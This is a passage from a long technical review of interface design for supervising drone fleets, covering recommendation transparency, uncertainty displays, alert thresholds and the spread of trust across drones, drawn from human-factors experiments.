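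The students in the 2024 experiment got better at telling right advice from wrong, because they accepted right advice more often and rejected wrong advice no less often. All of the benefit came on missions where the Recommender was right, and the students also became more inclined to agree with it. Two earlier experiments by the group found a similar shift towards agreement. The paper cites a 2021 study by Bhaskara and colleagues in which more transparency made people worse at both rejecting wrong advice and telling it from right advice.

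An explanation that makes operators more likely to agree with the automation may be acceptable when a wrong plan wastes a few minutes of searching, but it is harder to accept when a wrong plan sends a drone down near people. Designers should therefore decide whether accepting a wrong plan or rejecting a right one is worse before they judge an explanation by its overall score.

The two experiments used different kinds of mistakes, which may explain why participants in Mercado's experiment rejected more wrong plans while the Australian students did not. A warning that fog might affect speed pointed Mercado's participants to missing information that they could find in their messages. The students had to notice that a symbol was missing from a chart, or that one number was wrong, while everything else on the chart looked normal.

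The display should probably put the planner's inputs next to the information they came from. A rescue worker who sees "wind used in plan: 10 km/h" beside "latest report: 35 km/h" can quickly spot the error. If the two numbers are on different screens, she probably won't. The explanation must also come from the planner's actual calculation. If a language model writes a plausible reason afterwards, she may carefully check a fact that had no effect on the plan.

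### Confidence and uncertainty

Of the 131 students, 67 also saw a confidence label with each piece of the Recommender's advice. "Highly confident" meant that the advice was right 90 per cent of the time, and "somewhat confident" meant 60 per cent. Each label appeared on half of the missions.

The students clearly used the labels. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, they rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, and they took longer and reported higher workload. When it was highly confident, the opposite happened. These shifts roughly cancelled out, so students with the labels did no better overall than those without. The fuller explanation did not change this pattern. The researchers had hoped that a low-confidence label would prompt people to study the explanation and so find more mistakes, but they found no sign of this.

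Such a label may not help. If the advice is right 60 per cent of the time and the operator has no other information, she should still accept it every time, because the other plan is right only 40 per cent of the time. The label can improve her choices only if it makes her check the advice and the check reveals something. If it only makes her more suspicious, she will reject more right plans than wrong ones.

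An older study by McGuirl and Sarter, which the 2024 paper discusses, had a different result. Pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft were less likely to follow wrong advice when they could see the system's current confidence. But low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25 per cent of the time, so pilots could improve their record by rejecting all of it. Some did, and so rejected the low-confidence advice that was right as well. Software should not recommend advice that is wrong this often.

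Telling the operator exactly what is uncertain looks more useful than giving the whole plan a confidence label. "Somewhat confident" makes the rescue worker wonder about the whole plan, while "the wind report is an hour old" gives her one thing to check. This idea fits the results of the experiments by Mercado and by Loft's group, but the experiments differ in too many ways to prove it. The 2024 paper also suggests that overall confidence may help more when people have several tasks at once and need to decide where to look, or when low confidence is rare. A fleet operator often has several tasks at once, so it would be worth testing the labels while she does her other work.

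Designers also have to decide how to display uncertainty. Chen and colleagues concede that the research is far from clear, but they recommend ranges and graphics over bare probabilities, partly because people misjudge extreme probabilities. A rise from 95 to 99 per cent looks small, although the odds of success increase from 19:1 to 99:1. In an air traffic control experiment they describe, coloured ranges around an automated system's speed and heading helped people more than a single probability did. Adding the projected path did not significantly improve accuracy further.

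They also recommend telling military operators the chance of success instead of the chance of failure, because people tend to take greater risks to avoid a loss. Showing a rescue worker both would be safer, as in "reaches the gully in eight out of ten similar flights, turns back in two". If the wording alone would change her choice, she should see the wording that favours each plan.

### When extra information does harm

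The claim that more transparency is better holds up fairly well when a display adds reasons for a recommendation, but much less well when it adds further information. The clearest counterexample comes from experiments by Wright and colleagues, in which people guided a convoy with the help of an agent called RoboLeader. In the version that Bhaskara describes, one display only recommended a change of route, a second added a reason, such as dense fog in the area, and a third also gave the age of the report, such as one hour.

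People wrongly accepted the agent's recommendation least often with the second display. Adding the age of the report removed that benefit. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload* (2016), Wright, Chen and colleagues report that this ambiguous information increased effort and complacent behaviour. Participants had to judge for themselves whether hour-old fog was still there, and the age alone gave them little basis for doing so. A message such as "The fog may have cleared, so check drone 3's camera" might have helped them more, though the experiment did not test this.

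According to Bhaskara, participants rated the second display lowest for trust and usability, even though they wrongly accepted the fewest recommendations with it. A designer who relied on their opinions would therefore have chosen the wrong display. Participants may have trusted the agent less because the reason shown made its mistakes easier to see, which is what Chen and colleagues would want.

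Another series of experiments used a robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. People understood its reasoning and anticipated its next state better when its display showed predictions as well as its current state and reasons. Adding uncertainty to the display didn't help further. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which covers two studies based on the SAT model, likewise reports that trust rose with transparency but did not rise further when the display included uncertainty. *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* warns that showing uncertainty may reduce both trust and usability.

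These results suggest that a designer should include an uncertain fact only if it could change what the operator does. If drone 2 is the better choice in any plausible wind, for example, the rescue worker does not need to know how old the wind report is. The results are not an argument against showing uncertainty in general, because lower trust is not necessarily bad.

### What operators ask for

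In *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, Zou and Borst (2025) of Delft University of Technology surveyed 12 air traffic controllers and 12 drone experts, all people who might supervise drone traffic. They asked what the participants would want to see when software reroutes drones around crewed aircraft near Rotterdam The Hague Airport. In the simplest case, a medical drone had to cross the path of a landing aircraft. In another, the software could not find a safe route. The busiest case had several drones with different missions.

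Zou and Borst distinguish *operational transparency*, which covers the proposed route, its purpose and its expected outcomes, from *engineering transparency*, which covers how the software found the route. An engineering display might show all the routes the software explored and the cost it assigned to each. Limits such as the drone's remaining range belong to both, because they determine which routes are possible and where the software searched.

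The distinction clears up an ambiguity in SAT's second level. "Drone 2 arrives first" and "the planner compared 400 routes" could both count as reasoning, but only the first helps the rescue worker judge the plan. Both groups in the survey rated operational information as more useful, and one controller wanted to know "why it gives this route and the disadvantage of this route" but saw no use in knowing how the software found it.

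Controllers were more interested in engineering information when the software failed, because they wanted to find out what had gone wrong. They were less interested when several drones needed attention. Over a quarter of them never wanted to see the search process.

The groups agreed less about probability. Drone experts liked to see the probability that two aircraft would come too close, while controllers put more emphasis on where this would happen and how small the gap would be. One controller objected that a probability might not represent the danger very well. The objection is fair, because a display that gives only the probability doesn't show that a one per cent chance of a collision is much worse than a ten per cent chance of passing slightly closer than the rules allow.

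The survey used descriptions and still pictures, and none of the 24 participants had to make a decision while traffic was moving. It is good evidence of what they expected to find useful but, given the RoboLeader results, much weaker evidence of which display would help them choose correctly.

### Time pressure

Zou and Borst also describe ARTIMATION, a European project that offered controllers three displays for resolving conflicts between aircraft. The controllers preferred the one that showed only the proposed solution, because they had little time. They thought explanations would be useful in training, and wanted them hidden but available during real work.

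The experiments had mixed results on whether explanations slow operators down. Mercado's participants were no slower with more information, but Stowers's were. The students in the 2024 experiment were faster, although the difference was not significant for those who also saw confidence labels. A literature review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, mentions some evidence that transparency helped people start evasive manoeuvres sooner. An explanation can save time if it replaces a calculation that the operator would otherwise do in her head, as the bar charts did for the students, but it slows her down if it only gives her more to read.

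None of these experiments compared the same explanation under short and long deadlines. Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested the suggestion that an operator making an urgent decision needs only the proposed action and its predicted outcome. The students could use a graphic explanation within 25 seconds, but they had practised the task and had nothing else to do. A rescue worker may spend the first 15 of those seconds finishing with another drone, and will then probably read only the top line before accepting the plan.

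The time spent on explanations also depends on how often she has to read one. In the two-hour search described earlier, she reviewed 12 changes of plan and 109 marked pictures. An extra ten seconds for each plan would take two minutes, which is worthwhile if it prevents one bad decision. An extra ten seconds for each picture would take 18 minutes. Plans should therefore come with a written explanation, while an outline around the warm shape should be enough for most pictures.

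### What a recommendation should contain

For a plan that the operator has time to consider, the evidence favours a short recommendation with these parts:

- *The action and the deadline.* She needs to know what will happen if she doesn't answer, because the plan may go ahead or lapse.
- *The reason that decided the choice*, next to the information behind it. If arrival time separated the two drones, she does not need a comparison of their cameras.
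- *What the plan gives up*, compared with the best alternative. In the gully example, this is the unsearched part of strip 2.
- *The uncertainty that could reverse the choice*, with the point at which it would do so.

The recommendation for the gully could then read: "Send drone 2 to the north gully? It would arrive three minutes before drone 5 but leave a third of strip 2 unsearched until 15:10. Drone 5 is the better choice if gusts exceed 30 km/h. The last wind report is an hour old. If you don't answer by 14:32, all drones will continue as planned." She can read this in about 15 seconds and compare it with what the ground team has told her. One button can open the rest of the reasoning, and another can let anyone investigating a failure see the planner's search.

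The operator should be able to correct a plan's assumptions. The 2018 paper on SAT describes an example in which an agent has considered three constraints, one of which the operator knows is unimportant. She can tell it to ignore that constraint and plan again. If she can only accept or reject plans, she may have to choose between two that rest on the same mistake.

### When to withhold it

Sometimes the software should show the operator the options without recommending one, such as when an input that could decide the choice is missing or clearly wrong. If the planner is comparing two drones for a flight into a gully and has no wind data there, it can show each drone's arrival time and the gusts it can withstand. It can then leave the choice to the operator, who may be able to ask about the wind by radio. The software should also hold back a recommendation where past records show that the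 planner's first choice is wrong about as often as it is right, because a recommendation would then push the operator towards one plan without good reason.

People can benefit from such information even when they have no single plan to accept or reject. In a 2015 experiment by Wright and colleagues that Bhaskara reviews, participants chose among three routes for a team of soldiers and a robot. They used less fuel when the display gave reasons as well as colour-coded routes, but their fuel use rose again when it added predictions about the rest of the mission. The extra information also slowed them. The display therefore still needs to be short when the automation doesn't recommend a plan, and the operator has to do more of the comparison herself.

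If no safe plan exists, the software should show what rules out each option, such as battery range or a closed area, rather than present the least bad one as an ordinary recommendation. The operator may be able to change one of these limits, for example by asking for a landing place closer to the gully.

When two plans are almost equally good, the software should usually pick one within the limits the operator has already approved, without interrupting her. If she has neither the time nor the information to judge a plan, the software should act within those limits or have the drones hold in a safe place until she can consider it.

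## Showing the state of the whole fleet

Most of the time, the operator has no plan to approve and only needs to know whether the fleet is doing what it should. She can read every battery level, height and position for six drones, but 30 drones with five values each would give her 150 values that change while she reads. A designer can replace these with a summary, such as "30 drones active, 62% of the area searched", but the summary will look the same when one drone is in trouble.

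### Individual and group transparency

*The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of transparency. *Individual*, or micro-level, transparency shows each drone's state and intentions. *Group*, or macro-level, transparency combines the drones' data into an overall picture. Either can cover all three levels of the SAT model.

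Suppose 30 drones are searching a valley in three groups of ten. Five minutes ago, drone 17 flew under a cliff and lost the satellite signal it uses to find its position. Since then it has estimated its position from its speed and heading, but the wind has pushed it 150 metres to one side. It is flying steadily, its camera works and it has raised no alert. Each drone photographs a strip 50 metres wide, so drone 17 is now photographing another drone's strip while the software marks drone 17's assigned strip as searched.

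| Display | What it reveals | What it conceals |
|---|---|---|
| Individual: a row of data for each drone | Drone 17's row reads "last position fix: 5 min ago" | This is one row among 30, and no row shows the unsearched ground |
| Group: a map coloured by ground searched, with totals | Which areas are finished and which group is behind | Drone 17's strip has the same colour as ground that a drone really photographed |
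| Group, with exceptions marked | Group B is on schedule, apart from drone 17 and its doubtful strip | Any fault that the software does not check for |

Reading the rows at two seconds each would take the operator a minute per round and leave her little time for anything else. An average would not help either, because if the other 29 drones' positions are accurate to within two metres, the average error is at most (29 × 2 + 150)/30 = 6.9 metres, which looks harmless. A summary should therefore show the average, the worst value and the number of drones with no position fix.

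All three displays would fail if drone 17 reported its calculated position as confirmed by satellite. To catch this, the software would need an independent check, such as comparing the camera's pictures with the map. An all-green display, like the one before the Orlando light-show accident, means only that no check has failed.

### Experiments with group displays

*Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence for group displays. Participants helped four groups of 200 simulated drones choose the best sites in a city. One display showed all 800 drones as coloured symbols. The other showed one icon for each group, with four boxes, each growing brighter as more of the group's drones entered a given state, such as exploring or moving to a chosen site. With either display, participants could open windows with more detail.

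While they worked, participants answered questions such as which groups were investigating target 3. They answered 90 per cent correctly with the icons and 65 per cent with the individual drones. But the two displays were tested in separate evaluations at different universities, with 28 people analysed in each, so differences between the participants may explain part of the gap. The example questions are also about groups and targets, which the icons showed directly. The experiment does not show whether anyone would have noticed a single faulty drone.

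The icons were not enough by themselves. Participants who used them kept so many detail windows open that their screens were slightly more cluttered than those with 800 symbols. They also did not choose significantly better sites.

In *Designing a User-Centered Interaction Interface for Human–Swarm Teaming*, Divband Soorati, Clark and colleagues (2021) asked 100 people online which of two swarm displays they preferred. Each person watched a 35-second video of 50 drones shown as dots, then one of the swarm as a heat map, coloured by how densely the drones covered each area. The heat map scored higher for usability and acceptance. For a larger swarm, 79 people preferred it, as did 72 when time was critical, but 74 preferred the dots for detecting errors.

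With 100 people, the margin of error on that last figure is about nine percentage points, so the preference is clear. But none of the participants had to find an error, and a larger sample would only make the estimate of their preference more precise. Divband Soorati and colleagues suggest using a heat map as the main display and showing individual drones as a diagnostic tool, which seems a reasonable reading of the answers.

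They also designed a *confidence map*, which shows how reliable the swarm's information about each place is. Confidence is highest where a drone has just been and fades as the information ages. This would help keep an operator from mistaking an hour-old observation for a current one. But it would not reveal drone 17's mistake, because the map would show high confidence in the strip where the drone only appeared to be. To do that, the map would have to account for uncertainty about the drone's position as well as the age of its data.

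### FleetScape and the limit at about ten drones

*FleetScape* combines group and individual displays. The pilot wears a headset and sees a miniature city on a virtual table, with the drones, their routes and the surfaces they have scanned. A flat map beside it gives a steady overview, and a status board lists the drones and their alerts. The table shows the selected drone in detail and the others as simple markers.

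The table zooms in gently on a selected drone. An earlier version also turned and followed the drone, but pilots complained that they lost track of the wider mission.

Six experienced pilots used the system to supervise simulated inspections of five buildings. Each pilot completed three seven-minute sessions, with 5, 10 and 15 drones in varying order. Some drones lost their satellite position during the sessions, and the pilot could fly one drone at a time by hand. The researchers paused each session three times, hid the display and asked about the mission's progress and the drones' status.

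| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the mission (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

As the fleet grew, the pilots kept much of their awareness of the mission but lost track of which drones had stopped and why. Their awareness of the mission also changed, as they got better at naming the buildings where drones were working but worse at counting the buildings with finished surfaces. With 15 drones, some pilots stopped trying to improve the routes and mostly reacted to alerts. One said that "five will be comfortable, 10 will be pushing it".

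FleetScape's designers report a limit of around ten drones and treat five to ten as the practical range. Their results better support the lower end of that range, since pilots' awareness of drone status had already fallen at ten drones and hardly fell further at 15. But six pilots are too few to locate a limit. Given how much their scores varied, the true average score for awareness of drone status could plausibly lie between about 0.45 and 0.81 with ten drones, and between 0.36 and 0.86 with 15.

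The number of position failures also rose with the size of the fleet, so the study does not separate the effect of more drones from that of more faults. The fall in points covered per drone is weaker evidence than it looks, because the buildings had only 532 points in total and 15 drones could not have averaged more than 35.5 each. The pilots did not try an ordinary screen, so the study does not show that the virtual table is better than one.

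A small study like this is most useful for revealing problems with a design. If a difficulty affects one pilot in three, there is a 91 per cent chance that at least one of six pilots will run into it. Several pilots in the study had trouble selecting moving drones in crowded parts of the table and had to use the status board instead. Others wanted to group the drones by building so that they could monitor and command a group at a time.

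### Better pictures and likely places

In the 2023 experiment by Abioye and colleagues, 120 online participants directed a simulated drone swarm searching for casualties. The drones sent back low-quality pictures, and participants had to decide whether each picture showed a casualty. One group could also request a better picture, but had to wait while a drone flew back to take it.

| | Low-quality pictures only | Better pictures on request |
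|---|---|---|
| Pictures classified | 720 | 656 |
| Classified correctly | 524 (73%) | 570 (87%) |
| Real casualties dismissed | 83 | 49 |

Participants who could request better pictures reported more trust in the swarm and a higher workload. They did not identify significantly more casualties correctly, partly because they got through fewer pictures. Abioye and colleagues conclude that the two groups performed similarly overall, but their score gives speed twice the weight of accuracy. A rescue service would probably give accuracy more weight, because someone can still check a picture left in the queue but is unlikely to return to a casualty the operator has dismissed.

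The experiment also compared two eight-minute scenarios, one with 8 pictures and one with 12. The number of pictures had no significant effect on ratings of trust, workload or performance. However, participants classified an average of only 4.5 pictures in the first scenario and 7 in the second, so designers can learn little from this comparison about an operator who receives a picture every few seconds.

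A map can also show where to look. *Fostering Trust Through User Interface Design in Multi-Drone Search and Rescue* (Ahlskog, Bahodi and colleagues, 2024), a study from Aalborg University in Denmark, tested this with ten Swedish search-and-rescue professionals. Each supervised two simulated searches of about ten minutes. In one, a heat map showed where the missing person was most likely to be, according to a model of how lost people behave.

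The researchers report lower workload and greater trust with the heat map. The evidence for greater trust is weak, because only one of 12 statements about trust showed a significant difference. With 12 independent tests at the usual five per cent level, there is a 46 per cent chance of getting at least one such result by luck. The average difference in workload was too slight to measure reliably with ten people.

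When the researchers paused the searches, participants answered only 54 per cent of the questions correctly. Only two of the ten could tell how many drones were flying over the heat map. Participants liked the map, but they could not easily see where the drones were in relation to it. Their comments may be more useful to a designer than their scores. They found the system messages too frequent, and one wanted warnings to stay in a list until dismissed. Another wanted to choose between sending a drone home and landing it at once when its battery was low.

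### The minimum contents of a fleet display

These findings, together with the example of drone 17, suggest six things that the operator should be able to find for every group.

| What to show | Example for group B | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The group's goal | Search the east slope by 15:30 | She sees movement but cannot judge whether it is useful |
| Who or what is in control | Software, except drone 12, which the operator is flying | She and the software may each leave a problem to the other |
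| Deviations from the plan | Drone 17 may be 150 m off its strip | A normal total hides the unsearched ground |
| Age of the data | Last message 2 seconds ago; drone 17's last position fix 5 minutes ago | An old position looks current |
| Remaining options | Drone 17 can climb to look for a signal or land; it has 11 minutes of battery | She chooses an action that the drone cannot carry out |
| A route to the single drone | Selecting drone 17 opens its camera and recent history | She knows that something is wrong but has to search for the cause |

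A label and a colour can often show the goal, as in the OFFSET display. Showing who controls a drone requires a separate mark that looks the same in every view. In *FleetScape*, taking over a drone changes its status on the table, the map and the status board at the same time.

The display should show both the time since a drone's last message and the age of the measurement in it. Drone 17's messages arrive every few seconds, so a display that shows only the state of the radio link will make all its data look fresh. The map should also mark drone 17's strip as doubtful from the moment the drone lost its position fix, because the operator may have to send another drone to search it again.

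The options the display offers must suit the fault. A drone that cannot determine its position cannot be relied on to fly home, so the display should not offer that as an ordinary choice. One pilot in the FleetScape study dealt with such failures by flying the drone by hand to a more open space and then restarting its automatic mission. While the operator takes over one drone in a similar way, the summary of the other 29 should stay in view, and she should be able to return to it with one action.

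### Setting the threshold for an alert

Alerts save the operator from having to scan every row. *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) tested their effect on 21 people who supervised three or six simulated robots. Every five seconds a robot strayed from its path, and participants had to steer it back before it stopped completely. With six robots, the median number that stopped was two without alerts and zero with them. Alerts also helped participants correct a stray robot about two seconds faster with six robots and one second faster with three. The rate of faults was the same for both fleet sizes, so alerts seem to help more when there are more places to look.

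Every warning in that experiment was genuine. In real use, a designer has to choose a threshold for warnings, and a higher one reduces false alarms but misses more faults. Suppose that once a second the software compares each drone's satellite position with a position calculated from its movement. In a healthy drone, the difference varies randomly around zero with standard deviation σ. A fault shifts the average difference by 4σ.

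If the differences follow a normal distribution and the software raises an alert whenever one exceeds a threshold γ in either direction, the chances on a single check are:

False alarm: 2Q(γ/σ)

Detection: Q((γ − 4σ)/σ) + Q((γ + 4σ)/σ)

Q(x) is the chance that a normally distributed value lies more than x standard deviations above its average. Thirty drones make 108,000 checks an hour, which gives the following rates.

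| Threshold | Chance of detecting the fault on one check | False alarms per hour from 30 drones |
|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 84% | 292 |
| 4σ | 50% | 7 |
| 5σ | 16% | 0.06 |

The formulas come from *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), which deals with the same problem across 100,000 sensor channels. It recommends combining evidence over time instead of relying on one very high threshold. If the software raises an alarm only after three checks in a row above 3σ, the 30 drones will produce about one false alarm every 470 hours. The software will still have a 60 per cent chance of catching the fault within three seconds, and further chances after that.

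This calculation assumes that errors on successive checks are independent, but they often aren't. For example, a signal reflected off a cliff can distort several readings in a row, so a designer should measure the rate in flight. Waiting can also miss real faults that appear only briefly. *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* (2018) warns that filtering alarms in this way may suppress a genuine one that occurs only once.

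How readily a safety system should intervene depends on whether a missed hazard or a needless intervention does more harm. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts lift doors with a system that automatically steers an aircraft away from the ground. The doors should almost never miss a person, even if they sometimes reopen for no reason, whereas the aircraft system should almost never take over needlessly, because that would interrupt the mission and lose the pilot's trust. In a search, a drone descending near people should therefore stop if its position is even slightly uncertain, while a drone high above empty ground can wait for more evidence.

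Alerts can also escalate in stages. In *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (2025), an indicator turns yellow as a reading approaches a threshold and red, with a single chime, when the reading passes it. If the reading stays past the threshold for more than ten seconds, a prompt starts flashing. The operator can move the threshold with a slider, which is useful when conditions change. But the display should keep the setting visible, or the next operator may assume the fleet is healthy when alerts are rare only because the threshold was changed.

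### When every drone can raise an alarm

An operator flying a single drone can easily tolerate one false alarm an hour. At the same rate, 30 drones produce 30 false alarms an hour, or one every two minutes on average. If the operator takes 20 seconds to check each one, checking them takes ten minutes of every hour. The alarms will also be unevenly spaced. If they arrive at random, about a quarter of all two-minute periods will contain two or more.

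Most of this checking will turn up nothing. If each drone loses its position once in 100 flying hours, the fleet will have 0.3 real losses an hour alongside the 30 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 100 will be genuine. To limit the whole fleet to one false alarm an hour, each drone can produce no more than one every 30 hours, counting battery, camera, position and every other kind of alarm.

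Percentages can make false alarms look rarer than they are. In a test of a warning system for cars, *Evidence of Absence* (2026) reports that a false-positive limit of one per cent produced 58 false alarms per hour and a limit of five per cent produced 262. The hazard-free recordings lasted only about six minutes, so the hourly rates are rough. Still, a supplier who quotes a one per cent false-alarm rate should also give the number of false alarms per flying hour.

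The software can reduce the load by combining alarms with a common cause. If 12 drones lose their satellite signal together, the operator needs one alert that reads "12 of 30 drones have no position fix", with the drones listed underneath. The software also needs to rank the remaining alerts. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (2011) describes a military system with four priorities, the highest generally for threats to life and lower ones for threats to the plan. FleetScape's designers suggest ranking combinations of faults too, so that a drone with a low battery and no position fix comes before one with only a low battery.

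A designer could go further and show only the alarm at the top of the ranking. Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested this in two experiments in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*. In each, about 30 people looked for victims with simulated ground robots and rescued robots that failed. With six robots, participants who could see all the alarms took a total of 933 seconds to notice the faults, compared with 1,210 seconds without alarms. Those who saw one alarm at a time took 1,120 seconds, which was not significantly better than having no alarms.

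The second experiment used eight robots and faults that took different amounts of time to fix.

| Alarms shown | Faults fixed | Visible victims missed |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 17.8 | 15 |
| One at a time, oldest first | 15.7 | 11 |
| One at a time, quickest to fix first | 17.0 | 13 |

Participants who saw every alarm fixed the most faults but missed the most victims and were the most frustrated. The total number of victims found did not differ significantly. An operator who mainly looks at pictures may therefore do better with a short list of urgent alarms than with all of them, while a colleague who looks after the drones should see the full list.

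The list should rank alarms by the harm that waiting would do, and keep each one until the operator clears it. Putting the quickest repairs first is efficient, but it would leave drone 17 behind every easier problem while the software went on marking unsearched ground as searched. In a pretest for the second experiment, this kind of fault, where a robot's position on the map stops updating, took the longest to fix.

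## How trust forms when several drones differ in reliability

Once the operator discovers that drone 17 has been photographing the wrong strip, she must decide how far to trust the other 29. Checking every drone's position would take several minutes and probably turn up nothing, but if she checks none, she may miss a second drone with the same fault. Her choice will depend on how she came to trust the drones and whether she thinks of them as 30 separate machines or a single system.

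### Where trust comes from

In a 2015 review of research on trust in automation, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir divide trust into three kinds by its source. *Dispositional* trust is an operator's lasting tendency to trust machines in general. *Situational* trust depends on the circumstances, such as the risk, the workload and how confident she feels that day. *Learned* trust comes from what she had heard about the system before using it and what she has seen it do since. A designer can't change an operator's disposition but can do much to influence what she learns.

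Lee and See's distinction between what automation achieves, how it works and what it is for helps explain what the operator should learn from a fault. Drone 17's performance shows only that one drone lost one strip. If she also knows how the drone works, she can work out that any drone under a cliff may lose its satellite signal. If she knows that its designers built it for open country, she can expect more trouble in the gorge. Its performance gives her a reason to distrust drone 17, but the other two kinds of information help her decide which other drones to check.

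In *Exploring the relationship between operator experience, propensity to trust automation*, Grindley, Cherrett and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38 drone operators. Those with at least 100 hours of flying crewed aircraft were no less inclined than the others to trust automation in general, but they rated drone systems as significantly less trustworthy. They may have recognised real weaknesses in drones, or judged them by the standards of crewed aircraft. The survey measured opinions, so it can't show whose ratings were more accurate.

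Parnell, Fischer and colleagues, another group at the University of Southampton, interviewed six drone operators for *Trustworthy UAV relationships*. When the operators talked about trust, they mentioned their own past experience most often, although the interviewers had asked them about that experience. None had flown a swarm. When they imagined doing so, they worried about whether the drones would work as a unit and what the rest would do if one failed. For now, most new swarm operators will have to base their initial trust on what other people have told them.

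### When distrust ought to spread

An operator who judges each drone on its own record has *component-specific trust*. If she judges every drone by the record of the whole fleet, she has *system-wide trust*, and a single unreliable drone will lower her trust in the reliable ones. Researchers call this loss the *pull-down effect*.

The pull-down effect wastes the operator's time on good drones and can leave her too little time to check the bad one. Suppose four drones label 100 pictures each. Drone 1 is right 70 per cent of the time, the others are always right, and the operator has time to check 100 of the 400 labels. If she checks only drone 1's labels, she catches all 30 errors. If she distrusts the four drones equally and divides her checks evenly, she checks 25 of drone 1's labels and catches seven or eight errors.

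A fault in one drone should sometimes lower the operator's trust in the others. Suppose that nine faults in ten affect a single drone, and one in ten has a cause that the whole fleet shares, such as a bad software update. When drone 5's detector fails, there is about a 10 per cent chance that the others have the same fault, which justifies a quick check of drone 2. If drone 2 has it too, and isolated faults affect only 2 per cent of drones, the chance of a shared cause rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02), or about 85 per cent. The operator should then stop relying on that detector in every drone until someone has checked each one.

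Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, make a similar point about a processing plant that is safe only when every part works. Its operator should stop using all the parts when one becomes unreliable. But in most experiments on the pull-down effect, the other machines were perfectly reliable, so the researchers could treat any spread of distrust as a mistake, even though participants did not always have enough information to know that those machines were reliable.

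### From gauges to drones

In the earliest experiments, in the 1990s, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, each of which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. According to Lopez and colleagues, one subsystem failed occasionally, and participants' trust in it could change without affecting their trust in the other two.

David Keller and Stephen Rice found the opposite in *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009). Their participants flew a simulated drone while watching two gauges for faults. Each gauge had an automated aid whose advice was right 100, 85 or 75 per cent of the time. An unreliable aid on one gauge lowered trust in the reliable aid on the other.

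With only two gauges, the unreliable aid made up half of the system. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes later experiments that reduced this share. Rice and Geels used four gauges, and Geels-Blair and colleagues used eight, of which only one had an aid that was right 70 per cent of the time. Distrust still spread, and false alarms spread it more than missed faults did. A false alarm interrupts the operator, but she may never learn of a missed fault. A drone that keeps raising false alarms could therefore reduce her trust in the other drones as well as take up her time.

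Rice and colleagues also ran two online surveys. In one, 94 people imagined a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake. They trusted the autopilot, flaps, landing gear and even the seat video less than people who had imagined an uneventful flight. In the other, 120 people imagined a hire car with a faulty fuel warning light, and their distrust spread to equipment such as the brakes. People who generally felt more negative about failing automation lost more trust in the devices that had not failed. These feelings explained about a fifth of the variation in lost trust, while age, gender and education did not predict it.

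These answers are weak evidence that the respondents made a mistake. A passenger who sees the oxygen masks drop for no reason has learned something about the airline's maintenance, and has no record of how well the landing gear has worked to weigh against that. The surveys also could not show whether anyone would have behaved differently.

Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) studied the same question with drones in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, and Shaw (2022) gives the full design in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*. In the study, 161 students each supervised four simulated drones that flew to targets and labelled them as friendly or enemy. Students could accept a label straight away or first look at the picture for up to 2.5 seconds. In half of the conditions, drone 1 was right only 70 per cent of the time. The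 other three drones were always right. Some students learned each drone's accuracy beforehand and received feedback after every answer, while the rest had neither.

Students without this information gave all four drones similar trust ratings and checked them about equally often, even when drone 1 was unreliable. Those with the information rated drone 1 lower than the others, so their trust was better calibrated, but they did not perform better. Walliser and colleagues report that informed students with an unreliable drone still checked more pictures, spent longer on them and trusted the three perfect drones less than they should have.

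These students checked drones 2 to 4 even though they knew those drones were always right, so lack of information can't fully explain the effect. Perhaps checking a picture took so little time that it was easier to check them all than to remember which drone had sent each one. If so, an operator with 30 drones would find it even harder to remember each drone's record, and the display should show that record beside the drone's picture.

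### Making the drones look different

If operators confuse the drones with each other, giving each one a distinctive appearance might help. Kluck and colleagues tried this with four simulated drones in a target-identification task. Half of the participants had drones that looked alike, and the other half had drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape. According to Lopez and colleagues, distrust spread in both groups.

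In an experiment by Lopez and colleagues, 82 students adjusted the lights in four rooms of a simulated house, by hand or through a voice assistant. Some had a single assistant for all four rooms, while others had a different assistant for each room, with its own name and voice. The automation worked perfectly at first, then became only 60 per cent reliable in one room. Trust changed for every room among students with a single assistant, but fell only for the faulty assistant among those with four.

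The more useful lesson from this result is that people need to see which parts of a system can fail separately, which colour and shape do not show. The result does not show that drones need voices. A student with a single assistant was dealing with what seemed to be one machine that had started making mistakes, so it was reasonable to reconsider it everywhere. Both groups also reduced their use of the automation only in the faulty room, so the separate voices changed the trust students reported but not how they used the automation. Recognising 30 voices would also be a new problem for a fleet operator.

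### Degraded members of a swarm

Swarms are different because the operator commands the group and may never judge its members individually. In *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions, Reliance Intentions*, Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues had 23 people each supervise a simulated swarm of 256 robots that searched for targets. One minute into each three-minute trial, between 5 and 50 per cent of the robots stopped working properly. The participant could then change the swarm's heading once, and earned ten cents for every target found.

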